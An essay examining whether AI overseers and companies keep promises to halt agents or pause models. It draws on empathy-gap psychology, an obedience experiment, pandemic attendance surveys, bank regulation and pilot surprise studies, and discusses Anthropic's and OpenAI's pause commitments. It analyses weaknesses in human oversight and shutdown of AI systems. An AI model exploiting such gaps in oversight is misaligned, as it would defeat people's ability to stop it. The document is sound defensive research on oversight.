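Other teams have found similar effects. In one of Loewenstein's studies with Van Boven, 61% of people about to exercise thought thirst would bother them more than hunger if they were lost in the woods, compared with 92% of people who had just exercised. O'Brien and Ellsworth (2012) gave people salty snacks with or without water and asked about a lost hiker who shared their politics. Of the thirsty participants, 71% thought the hiker would find thirst the most unpleasant part, compared with 20% of the others. When the hiker's politics differed from theirs, the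 figures were 37% and 25%. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* extends the idea to disgust, in choices about eating unpleasant food.

The thirst studies are good evidence that people's present state sways their predictions, but they can't show which prediction is right, because they only compare judgements with each other and no participant was actually lost. *The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) has the same limitation, since male students answered questions about hypothetical sexual decisions while in an aroused or a neutral state. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis that repeated the study with 91 men and women, reports a smaller effect of arousal than the original, and some other experiments on arousal have found no clear effect. Research on heroin craving has a more basic weakness. One often-cited study had only 13 participants, which a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare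 flags as a small sample.

Replication failures in related research, though not of the empathy gap itself, give more reason for caution. One rival explanation of the embarrassment results comes from construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events more abstractly. They might therefore notice the benefits of a distant performance and overlook its awkward details. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 published studies of the theory with 6,513 people in total, and 19 failed to replicate. This weakens the rival explanation, but it also shows that most of a body of small psychology experiments can fail to replicate. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that a large replication project tested the claim that people prefer emotionally attractive options more when they are uncertain, and found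 a tiny difference in the opposite direction.

Calm people probably do tend to underestimate how much strong feeling will change their choices, since the pattern appears across several feelings and in some studies that recorded real decisions. How much they underestimate it is far less certain, because small published experiments tend to exaggerate effects. The dancing figures of 33% and 3% are therefore weak grounds for assuming that ten times as many overseers will promise to halt a system as will do it.

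### Do overseers resemble the students?

None of these experiments involved overseers, or professionals working under time pressure. The best reason to apply them anyway is that overseers can face embarrassment too. An on-call engineer might get an ambiguous alert at three in the morning. Halting the agent would stop a customer's payments, and if the alert turned out to be false, the engineer would have to explain the interruption to the customer, a manager and perhaps the whole company. Waiting ten minutes for more evidence would be more comfortable, and easy to justify.

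Embarrassment can influence people even when they are in physical danger. The 2012 article on the illusion of courage opens with a magazine's story about a waitress who began to choke at a party and ran to the toilets out of embarrassment, where somebody else happened to be present. An anecdote proves little, but Van Boven and colleagues also cite earlier research linking the wish to avoid embarrassment to failures to intervene in emergencies, disobey authority and criticise colleagues. A person overseeing AI may have to intervene, disobey and criticise at once.

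Experience may not protect overseers much. It didn't prevent the error among smokers or mothers, and even prompt feedback can teach people little. In an experiment that Van Boven and colleagues describe, buyers made offers for mugs and other small objects, and repeatedly underestimated how much the owners would want for them. Over four rounds the buyers learned to offer more, but when the experimenters introduced a different object, their offers dropped again, as if they had learned nothing. A team that learned from one incident how reluctant it was to halt a coding agent might still underestimate its reluctance to halt an agent that handles payments.

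Warning people about the error may not be enough either. Loewenstein cites a study whose participants learned the results of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which most people obeyed an experimenter's orders to give what they believed were powerful electric shocks. Most of the study's participants still thought they would have refused.

There are good reasons to doubt the comparison, though. A student who declines to dance harms nobody and gives up $2, whereas an overseer who declines to halt an agent may let it damage a hospital's records. Duty and the fear of a disaster both push overseers towards halting, and so does the embarrassment of having watched an agent do harm without stopping it. Overseers also have procedures, colleagues to consult and sometimes training, which can change how people respond to stress. They may also feel little emotion, because an alert on a screen is less frightening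 than a diving aeroplane, and alerts may become boring when there are a hundred a week.

The theory also explains little about slow decisions. Suppose that executives spend four days with lawyers deciding whether to withdraw a model, and decide against it because it would cost too much. They may have broken a promise that they made in an exercise, but probably because the cost was now real rather than because strong feeling overcame them. The empathy gap seems most relevant when one person has the authority to act, the evidence is ambiguous, there is little time and a mistake would be public. Some engineers who oversee AI systems work under these conditions, but few regulators do.

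### What the theory predicts for a tabletop exercise

To predict how overseers' actions will differ from what they said in a tabletop exercise, researchers using the theory must first specify which feeling the real incident will arouse. Embarrassment would make overseers slower to halt a system than they had said. Fear of the agent might make them quicker, lead them to shut down far more than they had planned, or freeze them. If researchers choose the feeling after the incident, they can make the theory fit any outcome, so no observation could disprove it.

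If the feeling is embarrassment, we would expect players to overstate how readily they will halt a system on ambiguous evidence, and to overstate it more when the halt is public and expensive. Suppose engineers promise in a tabletop to pause either of two agents within five minutes of an alert. One is an internal test agent that nobody depends on, and the other runs a customer's payments. The technical steps are the same. Later, in real incidents, the engineers take 10 minutes to pause the test agent and 40 to pause the payments agent. The test agent's delay looks like ordinary overoptimism about how long tasks take. The theory predicts the additional 30 minutes for the payments agent. Some of that time might be sensible checking, since a mistake would cost more, but the engineers could have allowed for that in the tabletop.

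If they had taken 10 minutes in both cases, or 40 in both, every promise would still have been wrong, but the result would count against the empathy gap as the explanation. So would finding that engineers who made their forecasts while anxious were no more accurate than calm ones. A single incident couldn't settle either point, because a missing password might have caused the delay.

Asking someone else to make the prediction is unlikely to correct the error. In a 2005 study by Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning, people who faced a real choice about dancing in front of an audience wanted $53 on average to do it. People who only imagined the choice thought they would want $21, and that another person who really faced it would want $13. A regulator or facilitator calmly predicting an engineer's behavior at the table could therefore be further off than the engineer. The tabletop may also add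 social pressure, because players answer in front of their colleagues and perhaps their boss. That makes it embarrassing to say "I'd probably wait", even though halting the AI may be the embarrassing choice in a real incident.

In Loewenstein's theory, calm people do have one advantage, because they can plan against a temptation they don't yet feel. In the evening, a person can easily put the alarm clock across the room because they don't yet feel the misery of getting up. An automatic shutdown rule of the kind that US agencies now recommend works in much the same way. But people take such precautions only if they expect to need them, and a team that believes its own promise to cut the agent off at once has little reason to set up a shutdown rule.

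## Do people and organisations keep promises once keeping them is costly?

An executive who says "we'll cut off the AI's access at once" in a tabletop exercise is making a promise as well as a forecast. The hot-cold empathy gap is one reason the promise might fail, but people also break promises without having misjudged their feelings. They may be unable to refuse someone in authority, or may calmly work out that they would now lose more by keeping their word than by breaking it.

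Promises also differ from private forecasts because other people rely on them. A company that promises to halt a dangerous model can win customers and regulators' goodwill as soon as people believe it, perhaps years before it has to halt anything. The promise is useful to the company even if it is a poor guide to what the company will do.

### An unethical request

In an experiment published in 2012, psychologists at VU University in Amsterdam tested whether students would go along with an unethical request. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each of 149 students for the names of a few fellow students, then described a study of sensory deprivation. The experimenter said that six people in Rome had already spent time in complete isolation, and that all of them had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had carried on because stopping would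 have spoiled the data.

The experimenter now wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked each participant to write a message persuading the friends they had named to take part. The message had to include at least two of the words "exciting", "incredible", "great" and "superb", and it couldn't mention the dangers. The experimenter also hinted at paid work in future. (The study in Rome was invented, and nobody sent the messages to the friends.)

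Participants had three minutes alone to think about it, then seven minutes in a second room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from a university committee that was supposedly still deciding whether to approve the study. They could write the message or refuse, and they could report the experimenter anonymously by putting a form in the mailbox. They could leave at any time without penalty.

Another 138 students read a detailed description of the situation and predicted what they would do and what the average student at their university would do.

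| Response | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refused | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the experimenter | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

These figures slightly understate compliance, because nine of the 14 participants who reported the experimenter had also written the message. In total, 123 of the 149 (83%) did what the experimenter asked.

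Some of the gap may come from what people noticed. Anyone reading the description learned that a mailbox and forms were available, while a student in the room had to spot them and realise what they were for. The psychologists suspect that some of those who refused never realised they could do more. A facilitator who asks "whom would you call?" similarly hints to players that they ought to call someone. But failing to notice the mailbox and forms doesn't explain why so many students obeyed, since they could refuse just by saying "no".

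The students expected the average student to behave worse than they would themselves, and this forecast was somewhat closer to the truth but still far from it. In the dancing study, people predicted others' behaviour less accurately than their own. So asking players what a typical colleague would do might improve predictions about some promises and worsen them for others.

The experiment is little help in predicting who will keep a promise. The participants who obeyed, refused and reported did not differ significantly on six personality traits, although the groups who refused and reported were too small to rule out modest differences. The forecasts came from separate students, so nobody knows whether participants who would have promised to refuse were more likely to do so.

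Obedience also depends a lot on the request. In *Defying unjust authority* (2010), two of the same psychologists, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person each time that person failed a trial. Only 30% followed the orders, and the rest refused at some point. No single correction would turn promises of defiance into accurate forecasts in both experiments.

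The closest parallel at an AI company is probably a manager asking an engineer to write an upbeat launch summary that leaves out a worrying test result. The engineer has a professional duty that the students lacked, usually has more than ten minutes to decide, and can talk to colleagues. But the engineer could also lose their job for refusing. A reporting channel helps only if people use it, and the students had an anonymous one in the room.

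### Health workers who said they might stay at home

Health workers, by contrast, may behave better than they say they will in surveys. Before and during the 2009 influenza pandemic, researchers asked staff in several countries whether they would come to work. *Will the community nurse continue to function during H1N1 influenza pandemic*, a study of nurses in Hong Kong, collects the earlier results, which implied that absence could reach half of all staff in the UK, 43% in Taiwan, a third in Australia, 28% in Germany and 16% in Hong Kong. Staff mainly cited fear for their own and their families' health, and a lack of protective equipment.

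These survey answers are unusual because they are unflattering. Respondents could easily have said they would come to work, but many did not say so. Players in a tabletop exercise may be less frank with colleagues listening.

The answers also depended on whether attendance was required. In a survey at a large US hospital, *Characterizing hospital workers' willingness to report to duty in an influenza pandemic*, 28% of staff said they were unlikely to come in if the hospital asked them to, but only 18% if it required them to. An overseer's promise to halt an agent may similarly depend on whether halting is requested, optional or part of the job.

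It's much harder to say how many of these people would have stayed away, because the surveys recorded intentions and not attendance in 2009 or during COVID-19. Hospitals in all these places kept running through both pandemics, which would have been difficult if a third or half of the staff had refused to work, so the highest figures were probably too pessimistic. This is only a rough check, because the figures were upper estimates and the 2009 pandemic was milder than many had feared. Some health workers in Taiwan did flee their hospitals or resign during the 2003 SARS outbreak because they thought the facilities for handling patients were inadequate.

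Overall absence rates wouldn't settle the matter either. *Healthcare workers' willingness to work during an influenza pandemic*, a review that pools many such surveys, notes that staff may be absent because they are ill, looking after relatives or refusing to work. Only refusal is a failure of willingness. In the surveys reviewed, the share willing to work ranged from a quarter of staff in one Nigerian study to all of the family doctors in an Australian one. In May 2009, as the pandemic was beginning, Damery, Wilson and colleagues warned in *Will the NHS continue to function in an influenza pandemic* that existing estimates of attendance were uncertain. A proper test would survey staff, follow the same people through a pandemic and record the reason for each absence.

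If health workers are more reliable than they predict, the likely reasons are duty, habit and colleagues who depend on them. On-call engineers have some of these reasons too. But halting a customer's system is a bigger step, because the engineer has to interrupt normal work, whereas a nurse keeps the promise by doing the normal job under worse conditions.

### A promise worth making and worth breaking

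Making a promise can be an organisation's best choice even when breaking it will be the best choice once it falls due. Economists call this time inconsistency, and it can lead organisations to break promises without any strong feeling or misjudgement.

Suppose an AI company is considering a promise to halt its new model if tests reveal a dangerous ability. The promise would win customers worth $10 million. The tests have a one-in-five chance of finding such an ability, and halting would then cost $30 million. If the company means to keep its word, the expected cost is 0.2 × 30 = $6 million, so it makes the promise because doing so is worth 10 − 6 = $4 million on average.

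A year later the tests do find something. The customers have already signed, so the $10 million no longer depends on what the company does next. Halting would cost $30 million and breaking the promise would cost, say, $12 million in lost trust, so the company saves $18 million by carrying on.

None of the amounts changed between the two decisions, and the executives could have predicted all of them. The executives also valued their options the same way both times, unlike people in an empathy gap, who value their options differently once they are aroused. But by the second decision, the executives had already collected the benefit of the promise, and only the cost was left.

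Customers who can do the same calculation won't believe the promise, so the company will never get its $10 million. It therefore has a reason to make breaking its word more expensive. If it deposited $20 million with someone who would keep the money after a breach, breaking the promise would cost $32 million, and halting would be cheaper. The example leaves out harm to outsiders, which could be far greater than $30 million without affecting the decision, unless the law or the executives' consciences made the company count it.

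A company might also break a promise because circumstances changed in a way nobody foresaw. If it had foreseen the change, it would have reserved the right to act as it did. This isn't time inconsistency, but outsiders may not be able to tell the difference.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a promise much like this one in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each would require. It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

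Anthropic took the precautions it could afford. In May 2025, it activated its stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, even though tests couldn't settle whether its models had become dangerous enough to need them. It later said it had done this at reasonable cost. In the same month, it narrowed the matching security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees who might be able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. This may well be right, but because the change came just as the standard took effect, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it was a sensible correction or a convenient one.

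On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the general commitment to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which one developer pauses while others move ahead with weak protections. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

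Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change: its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in Futurism).

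Semafor reported that a board member contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Odyssey, Ulysses expects to want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast. Competitive pressure is a good reason not to bind oneself in this way if following rivals really is the safer course. But a promise to pause is only useful if it holds under that pressure.

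Some of this fits time inconsistency. By Anthropic's account, the policy had already brought benefits by 2026. It had pushed the company's staff to build better safeguards, and within months of its publication OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. The hardest part, a long pause while rivals kept going, still lay ahead. Anthropic also says it recognised from the start that it probably couldn't achieve some of the later safeguards alone. It hoped that governments would be helping by then, and they mostly weren't. The lack of help was new information, and a company acting in good faith could reasonably revise its plans because of it. The evidence doesn't rule out either explanation, and both may be true.

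In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust and examines how far the company broke its promises. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments. People in organisations often have to keep promises that someone else made. This affects tabletop exercises too, because the executive who promised during the exercise to withdraw a model may have left by the time someone has to do it.

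In the February policy, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only under certain conditions. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic is therefore promising to wait when waiting is least likely to weaken its competitive position. This is a more informative forecast than the old promise because it shows when the company expects not to pause. But Anthropic would have to judge for itself which situation it was in, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so. It has also revised the policy four times since February, most recently in July, so anyone using the text as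 a forecast also has to predict the next revision.

Softer promises can be easier to keep. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set a public goal of becoming as good at finding weaknesses in its safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It met the goal in October 2026, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. The research was hard, but it didn't require Anthropic to give up any sales.

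On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause anyway in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the delay will last six weeks, or longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. News reports disagree about what Anthropic has paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training. The difference matters because a company that keeps training while holding back a release loses much less ground to its rivals.

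The delay is evidence against the most cynical view, that a company free to carry on always will. But it is a weak test of whether Anthropic would make a large sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. Anthropic was also facing mounting criticism from former close allies in AI safety. Its executives couldn't have been sure how investors would react. Still, a six-week delay when caution improves a company's reputation is a small sacrifice compared with an open-ended pause while competitors overtake it.

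### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI dealt with the same problem by writing an exception into its promise in advance. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards.

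Before OpenAI adjusts its safeguards in response to a rival's release, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to back this up. The reasoning is that a careless release elsewhere raises the risk to everyone, which limits how much good OpenAI's own safeguards can do.

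The conditions are sensible, and a company that used the clause openly would not be breaking its word. But the clause weakens the promise in a situation where keeping it would matter a great deal. Suppose three careful companies each block 99% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. Each careful company could argue that people with bad intentions will use the fourth model, so lowering its own figure to 90% makes no meaningful difference. All three would still block far more than the fourth. But if the fourth company later fixed its model, the other three would still be blocking only 90% unless they restored their safeguards.

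OpenAI would also make this judgement itself. A group of its safety leaders assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues more broadly that the framework leaves the required level of assurance so open that it "isn't much of a commitment".

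In a tabletop exercise, the executives of either company could sincerely say that they would halt a dangerous model. To predict the executives' behaviour, the organisers would also have to ask them what they would do if a competitor had released a similar model the week before.

### Bank regulators who had to act early

Governments have tried to solve this problem by law. In the US savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators often let troubled banks keep operating (known as forbearance), and the losses grew. *Bank Supervision*, a review by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that regulators could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of 72 cases. It recommended a "tripwire" system that would force them to act.

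Congress passed such a law in 1991. It sorts banks into five categories by their capital, which is roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the public deposit insurance fund must. As a bank's capital falls, regulators must take increasingly severe steps, known as prompt corrective action. When its tangible equity drops to 2% of its assets, they must generally close it within 90 days.

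GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined the law's first serious test, the financial crisis that began in 2007. Of 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010, 82.5% had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median time from watch list to failure was 631 days. Yet regulators often did little in response. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action (apart from the steps that the 1991 law required) until 180 days or less before they failed, and 28% faced none until 90 days or less before.

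Those figures later improved to 22% and 8%, perhaps because regulators learned from the early failures or because it's easier to be strict once a crisis is obvious.

The compulsory steps didn't save much money. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action and then failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for failed banks that never triggered the process. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO found a difference of one to three percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

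Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated the cost of delays in closing 433 banks that were shut between 2007 and 2014. They found that under a stricter rule that counts bad loans sooner, the banks would have reached the threshold for closure 12 to 18 months earlier on average. The delay could have cost as much as $18.5 billion, or 37% of the total cost of the closures, but this estimate depends on a rule that regulators weren't using at the time.

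Reviewers disagree somewhat about whether regulators broke the rules or the rules were too weak. In a joint review published by the Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the banking agencies' own inspectors general concluded that regulators had applied prompt corrective action appropriately. They blamed a sudden economic decline and a trigger based on capital, which tends to fall only after a bank's loans have gone bad. GAO agreed about the trigger. But the law also let regulators act sooner on other signs of trouble, and they didn't do so consistently. By the end of 2009, inspectors general had individually reviewed 50 of the costly failures and judged supervision slow and ineffective in all but two.

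Regulators could also influence whether the trigger was met, because even with a clear rule, someone had to decide which capital figure to use. In 2008, one agency allowed IndyMac, a large savings bank, to count new capital in a quarter that had already ended. IndyMac could therefore keep calling itself well capitalised and avoid restrictions on how it raised money, but it failed that July.

Supervisors can put off acting on a failing bank even when they are calm. A supervisor who wants to act early has to confront a bank that may still be reporting large profits. The bank's managers will dispute the criticism and may complain to politicians. Acting too early can also damage a healthy bank, and *Supervising Failing Banks* (Verner, 2026) lists overly restrictive supervision among the standing criticisms, alongside delay. If the supervisor waits, the bank might recover. The harm from a needless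 intervention is immediate and easily traced to the supervisor, while the harm from waiting comes later and falls mostly on other people.

Regulators told GAO that the law did help in one respect, by giving state officials the backing to close failing banks despite heavy pressure to hold off. A binding rule can therefore help those who already want to keep a promise, even if it doesn't make people want to act before it applies.

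An institute or regulator that watches a company's safety record worsen over a year, while the company insists it is fixing the problem, is in much the same position as a bank supervisor. The comparison doesn't fit an engineer who has ten minutes to stop an agent. Unlike bank supervisors, AI regulators generally can't close a firm, and they have no agreed measure like capital, so they have even more room to delay.

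### Feelings or incentives?

One way to tell whether strong feelings or incentives led people to break a promise is to see what they do once they have had time to calm down. Strong feelings usually fade in hours or days, and people often regret acting on them. Incentives last as long as keeping the promise has a downside. Bank supervisors had a median of 631 days to reconsider, and Anthropic rewrote its policy before the situation it feared had arrived, so neither was acting in the heat of the moment.

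| Promise | Likely reason for breaking it | Would a more stressful exercise reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| To refuse an unethical request | Mostly the discomfort of defying someone in authority | Possibly, if players believed that the request was real |
| To come to work in a pandemic | Fear, but also real danger and duties at home | Partly |
| To pause development of a model | Competition | No |
| To act early on a failing bank | Pressure from the bank, risk to the supervisor's career and late warning signs | No |

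The first row is the least certain because the psychologists in Amsterdam didn't measure what the students felt. The students had a quiet room and time to think, but they seem to have lacked the nerve to disappoint the person who had asked. An exercise might reproduce that difficulty if a senior manager walked in and asked the engineer to leave the agent running. Loud alarms and a ticking clock wouldn't.

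The causes can also be mixed. An engineer who hesitates to halt a payments agent may be embarrassed in the moment and also worried, with good reason, about being blamed for the interruption. A stressful exercise could bring out the embarrassment, but it would bring out the worry only if engineers thought their performance could affect their careers, and then many would do whatever the assessors wanted to see.

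For executives and regulators, making exercises more stressful would do little to make them more predictive. Organisers can wake a chief executive at three in the morning and deliver one piece of bad news after another, but the executive knows that no customer will leave and no competitor will pull ahead. In the numerical example, the company promises to halt because it hasn't yet lost $30 million by halting, and it won't lose that money in an exercise, however frightened everyone is. Organisers could better predict what the company will do by finding out who would bear that loss, who could change the promise and what they would lose by breaking it.

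## What do stress, surprise and boredom do to trained operators?

An engineer with ten minutes to stop an agent may have every incentive to act and still act badly, because people think less clearly under stress. Psychologists have found that this effect is fairly small on average. Surprise and boredom may be bigger problems for people who watch over machines.

### How much stress impairs thinking

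In a typical experiment, some participants are put under stress, for example by keeping a hand in ice water or performing in front of people who are judging them. They then take the same mental test as an unstressed group. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 of these studies, with 2,486 participants. It reports the difference between the groups in standard deviations, which the last column of the table converts into a rank, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If stress had no effect, the average stressed person would rank about 50th.

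| Ability | What it might mean for an overseer | Effect of stress | Average stressed person's rank among 100 unstressed people (100th is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Keeping track of which credentials are still active | −0.20 | 42nd |
| Cognitive flexibility | Dropping a first theory of what went wrong | −0.30 | 38th |
| Ignoring distractions | Reading one log while other alerts arrive | −0.21 | 42nd |
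| Holding back a habitual response | Not clicking "approve" out of habit | +0.30 | 62nd |

Stress barely affected working memory in easy tasks (−0.05) but impaired it more in demanding ones (−0.30), and harsher stressors did more harm than mild ones. In the most carefully controlled studies with demanding tasks, the estimated loss was about half a standard deviation. The result for flexibility comes from only six studies with 280 people, and the true effect could plausibly be close to zero.

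The apparent improvement in the last row is the least certain result. Dang (2017), in a commentary on the meta-analysis, argued that Shields and colleagues put several tests in the wrong category. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the categories but agreed that the effect of stress on inhibition (the last two rows) was unsettled, partly because few studies had tested whether people could hold back a response.

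A newer meta-analysis, *Isolating Working Memory Gating Processes Under Stress* (Calderan, Gambarota and colleagues, 2025), pooled 42 studies with 2,008 participants. Stress made people less accurate on working memory tasks only when they had to hold information in mind and keep updating it, and it didn't make them slower. An AI incident can easily require this kind of updating, since the list of affected systems may change with every alert.

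Stress doesn't make people worse at every kind of decision. According to *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, a 2016 meta-analysis found that stress had significant effects only where chasing rewards and taking risks was a losing strategy. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* pools 11 studies and reports no consistent tendency for stressed people to prefer a small sum now to a larger one later, which fits Loewenstein's view that strong feeling needn't make people short-sighted about money. But stress may make people worse at noticing their own mistakes. In *Hot metacognition*, Smith, Bisby and colleagues (2024) found that people judged their own accuracy less well after acute stress.

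Laboratory studies may understate the problem, because a real incident can be more frightening than ice water and last all night. But an engineer can write things down and ask a colleague to check them, which participants in a memory test can't do. Losses of this size could make someone miss a step or be slow to change their mind, but they are unlikely to explain why a whole team takes four times as long as it promised.

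### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators throughout their careers, so they are a good group for testing whether training protects people from the effects of surprise. In *The effectiveness of airline pilot training for abnormal events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 of them on an aerodynamic stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced these emergencies both in the form familiar from training and unexpectedly. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, they responded more slowly and carried out the procedures less correctly when surprised. Casner and colleagues didn't report checking how surprised the pilots were.

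*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) tested 20 pilots who averaged about 7,000 flying hours. After a briefing on how to recover from a stall, the pilots practised in a moving simulator, repeating the last exercise until they got it right. Each pilot then faced an identical stall twice, once by surprise and once expecting it. Half of them had the surprise stall first.

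In the expected version, the researchers told the pilot that a stall would come as the aircraft crossed a landmark. In the surprise version, they said the next part of the experiment was about illusions of movement. A few seconds before the landmark, they asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle. While the pilot was looking at the scale, a strong tailwind caused the stall.

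| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it correctly when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it correctly when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed down enough to prevent further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

On average, the pilots got 2.3 of the four steps right when they expected the stall and only 1.0 when they didn't. They also took 4.1 seconds to respond to the unexpected stall, compared with 2.0 for the expected one, although some of that delay came from looking away to the sickness scale. They had practised the recovery that same day, and they didn't report significantly more anxiety when the stall was a surprise. So people can fail to follow a procedure they have just rehearsed even if they aren't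 especially frightened.

Landman and colleagues explain this with the idea of a "frame", a mental picture of the situation that a person uses to interpret new information. A pilot who thinks the task is about illusions has to notice that the picture is wrong and replace it before the right procedure comes to mind, while a pilot who expects a stall already has the right picture. One of the surprised pilots described having to switch from a different "mental image" of the task.

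All 20 pilots still recovered safely both times, and they lost only about 185 feet more altitude when surprised. Someone who predicted that they would follow the procedure and save the aircraft would have been right about the outcome but badly wrong about the procedure. The pilots' scores in the expected version also show that the briefing and practice session hadn't made them fully proficient, so more thorough training might have protected them better.

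The effect of surprise also varied from pilot to pilot. Six got as many steps right as before, while five got three fewer, so the average loss is a poor estimate of any one pilot's loss.

Surprise is different from startle, the bodily jolt that follows something sudden and threatening. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, put 26 pilots through eight simulated flights. In one, heavy cargo slid noisily towards the tail, and in another lightning struck. While flying, the pilots heard numbers and had to click once for odd and twice for even. Those who felt more startled clicked more slowly, but surprise was not significantly associated with speed. This is compatible with the stall experiment, because pilots can sort numbers without working out what is happening to the aircraft.

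Startle probably matters less for AI overseers than for pilots. The Flight Safety Foundation cites research suggesting that a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds, which might be fatal for a pilot near the ground. An engineer responding to an incident would often still be logging in after 30 seconds. The effects of surprise could last much longer, since an engineer who mistakes an agent's behaviour for an ordinary software fault might spend an hour fixing the wrong thing. But the engineer has time to look up the procedure, unlike the pilots in the stall experiment.

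The procedure may not fit the emergency, though. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that "if this happens, do that" checklists can't keep up with the growing number of states an automated aircraft can be in. They expect the same problem for anyone who relies on increasingly autonomous systems, which includes people who oversee AI.

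### Correct instruments, misread

Expecting trouble doesn't always help, because people may expect the wrong kind. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off nearby. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that Navy investigators found the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. They also found that the crew misinterpreted data from the ship's Aegis defence system and concluded that the plane was descending at the speed of a fighter jet. *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus*, in the same newspaper, relays reports that the radar equipment had worked well and that the crew was in combat for the first time.

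The crew had very little time to correct the mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the ship destroyed the plane seven minutes after detecting it. The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators thought that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. In Landman and colleagues' terms, the crew's frame was an attack, and they read the numbers to fit it.

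The captain's starting assumption mattered too. *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the plane had *not* come to join the fight. Without that evidence, Rogers fired. An engineer watching a payments agent would probably start from the opposite assumption and leave the agent running until somebody proved it was doing harm. The same confusion that could make a captain act too soon could therefore make an engineer act too late.

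One disaster can't show how often trained crews make such mistakes, since crews who correctly identify an airliner under pressure don't make the news. The investigators also couldn't measure how much stress had contributed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, Congress's auditors had separately criticized the stress training of Aegis operators, so the crew may have been well trained on the equipment but less so for combat. Combat is also far more frightening than anything an engineer is likely to face at a desk.

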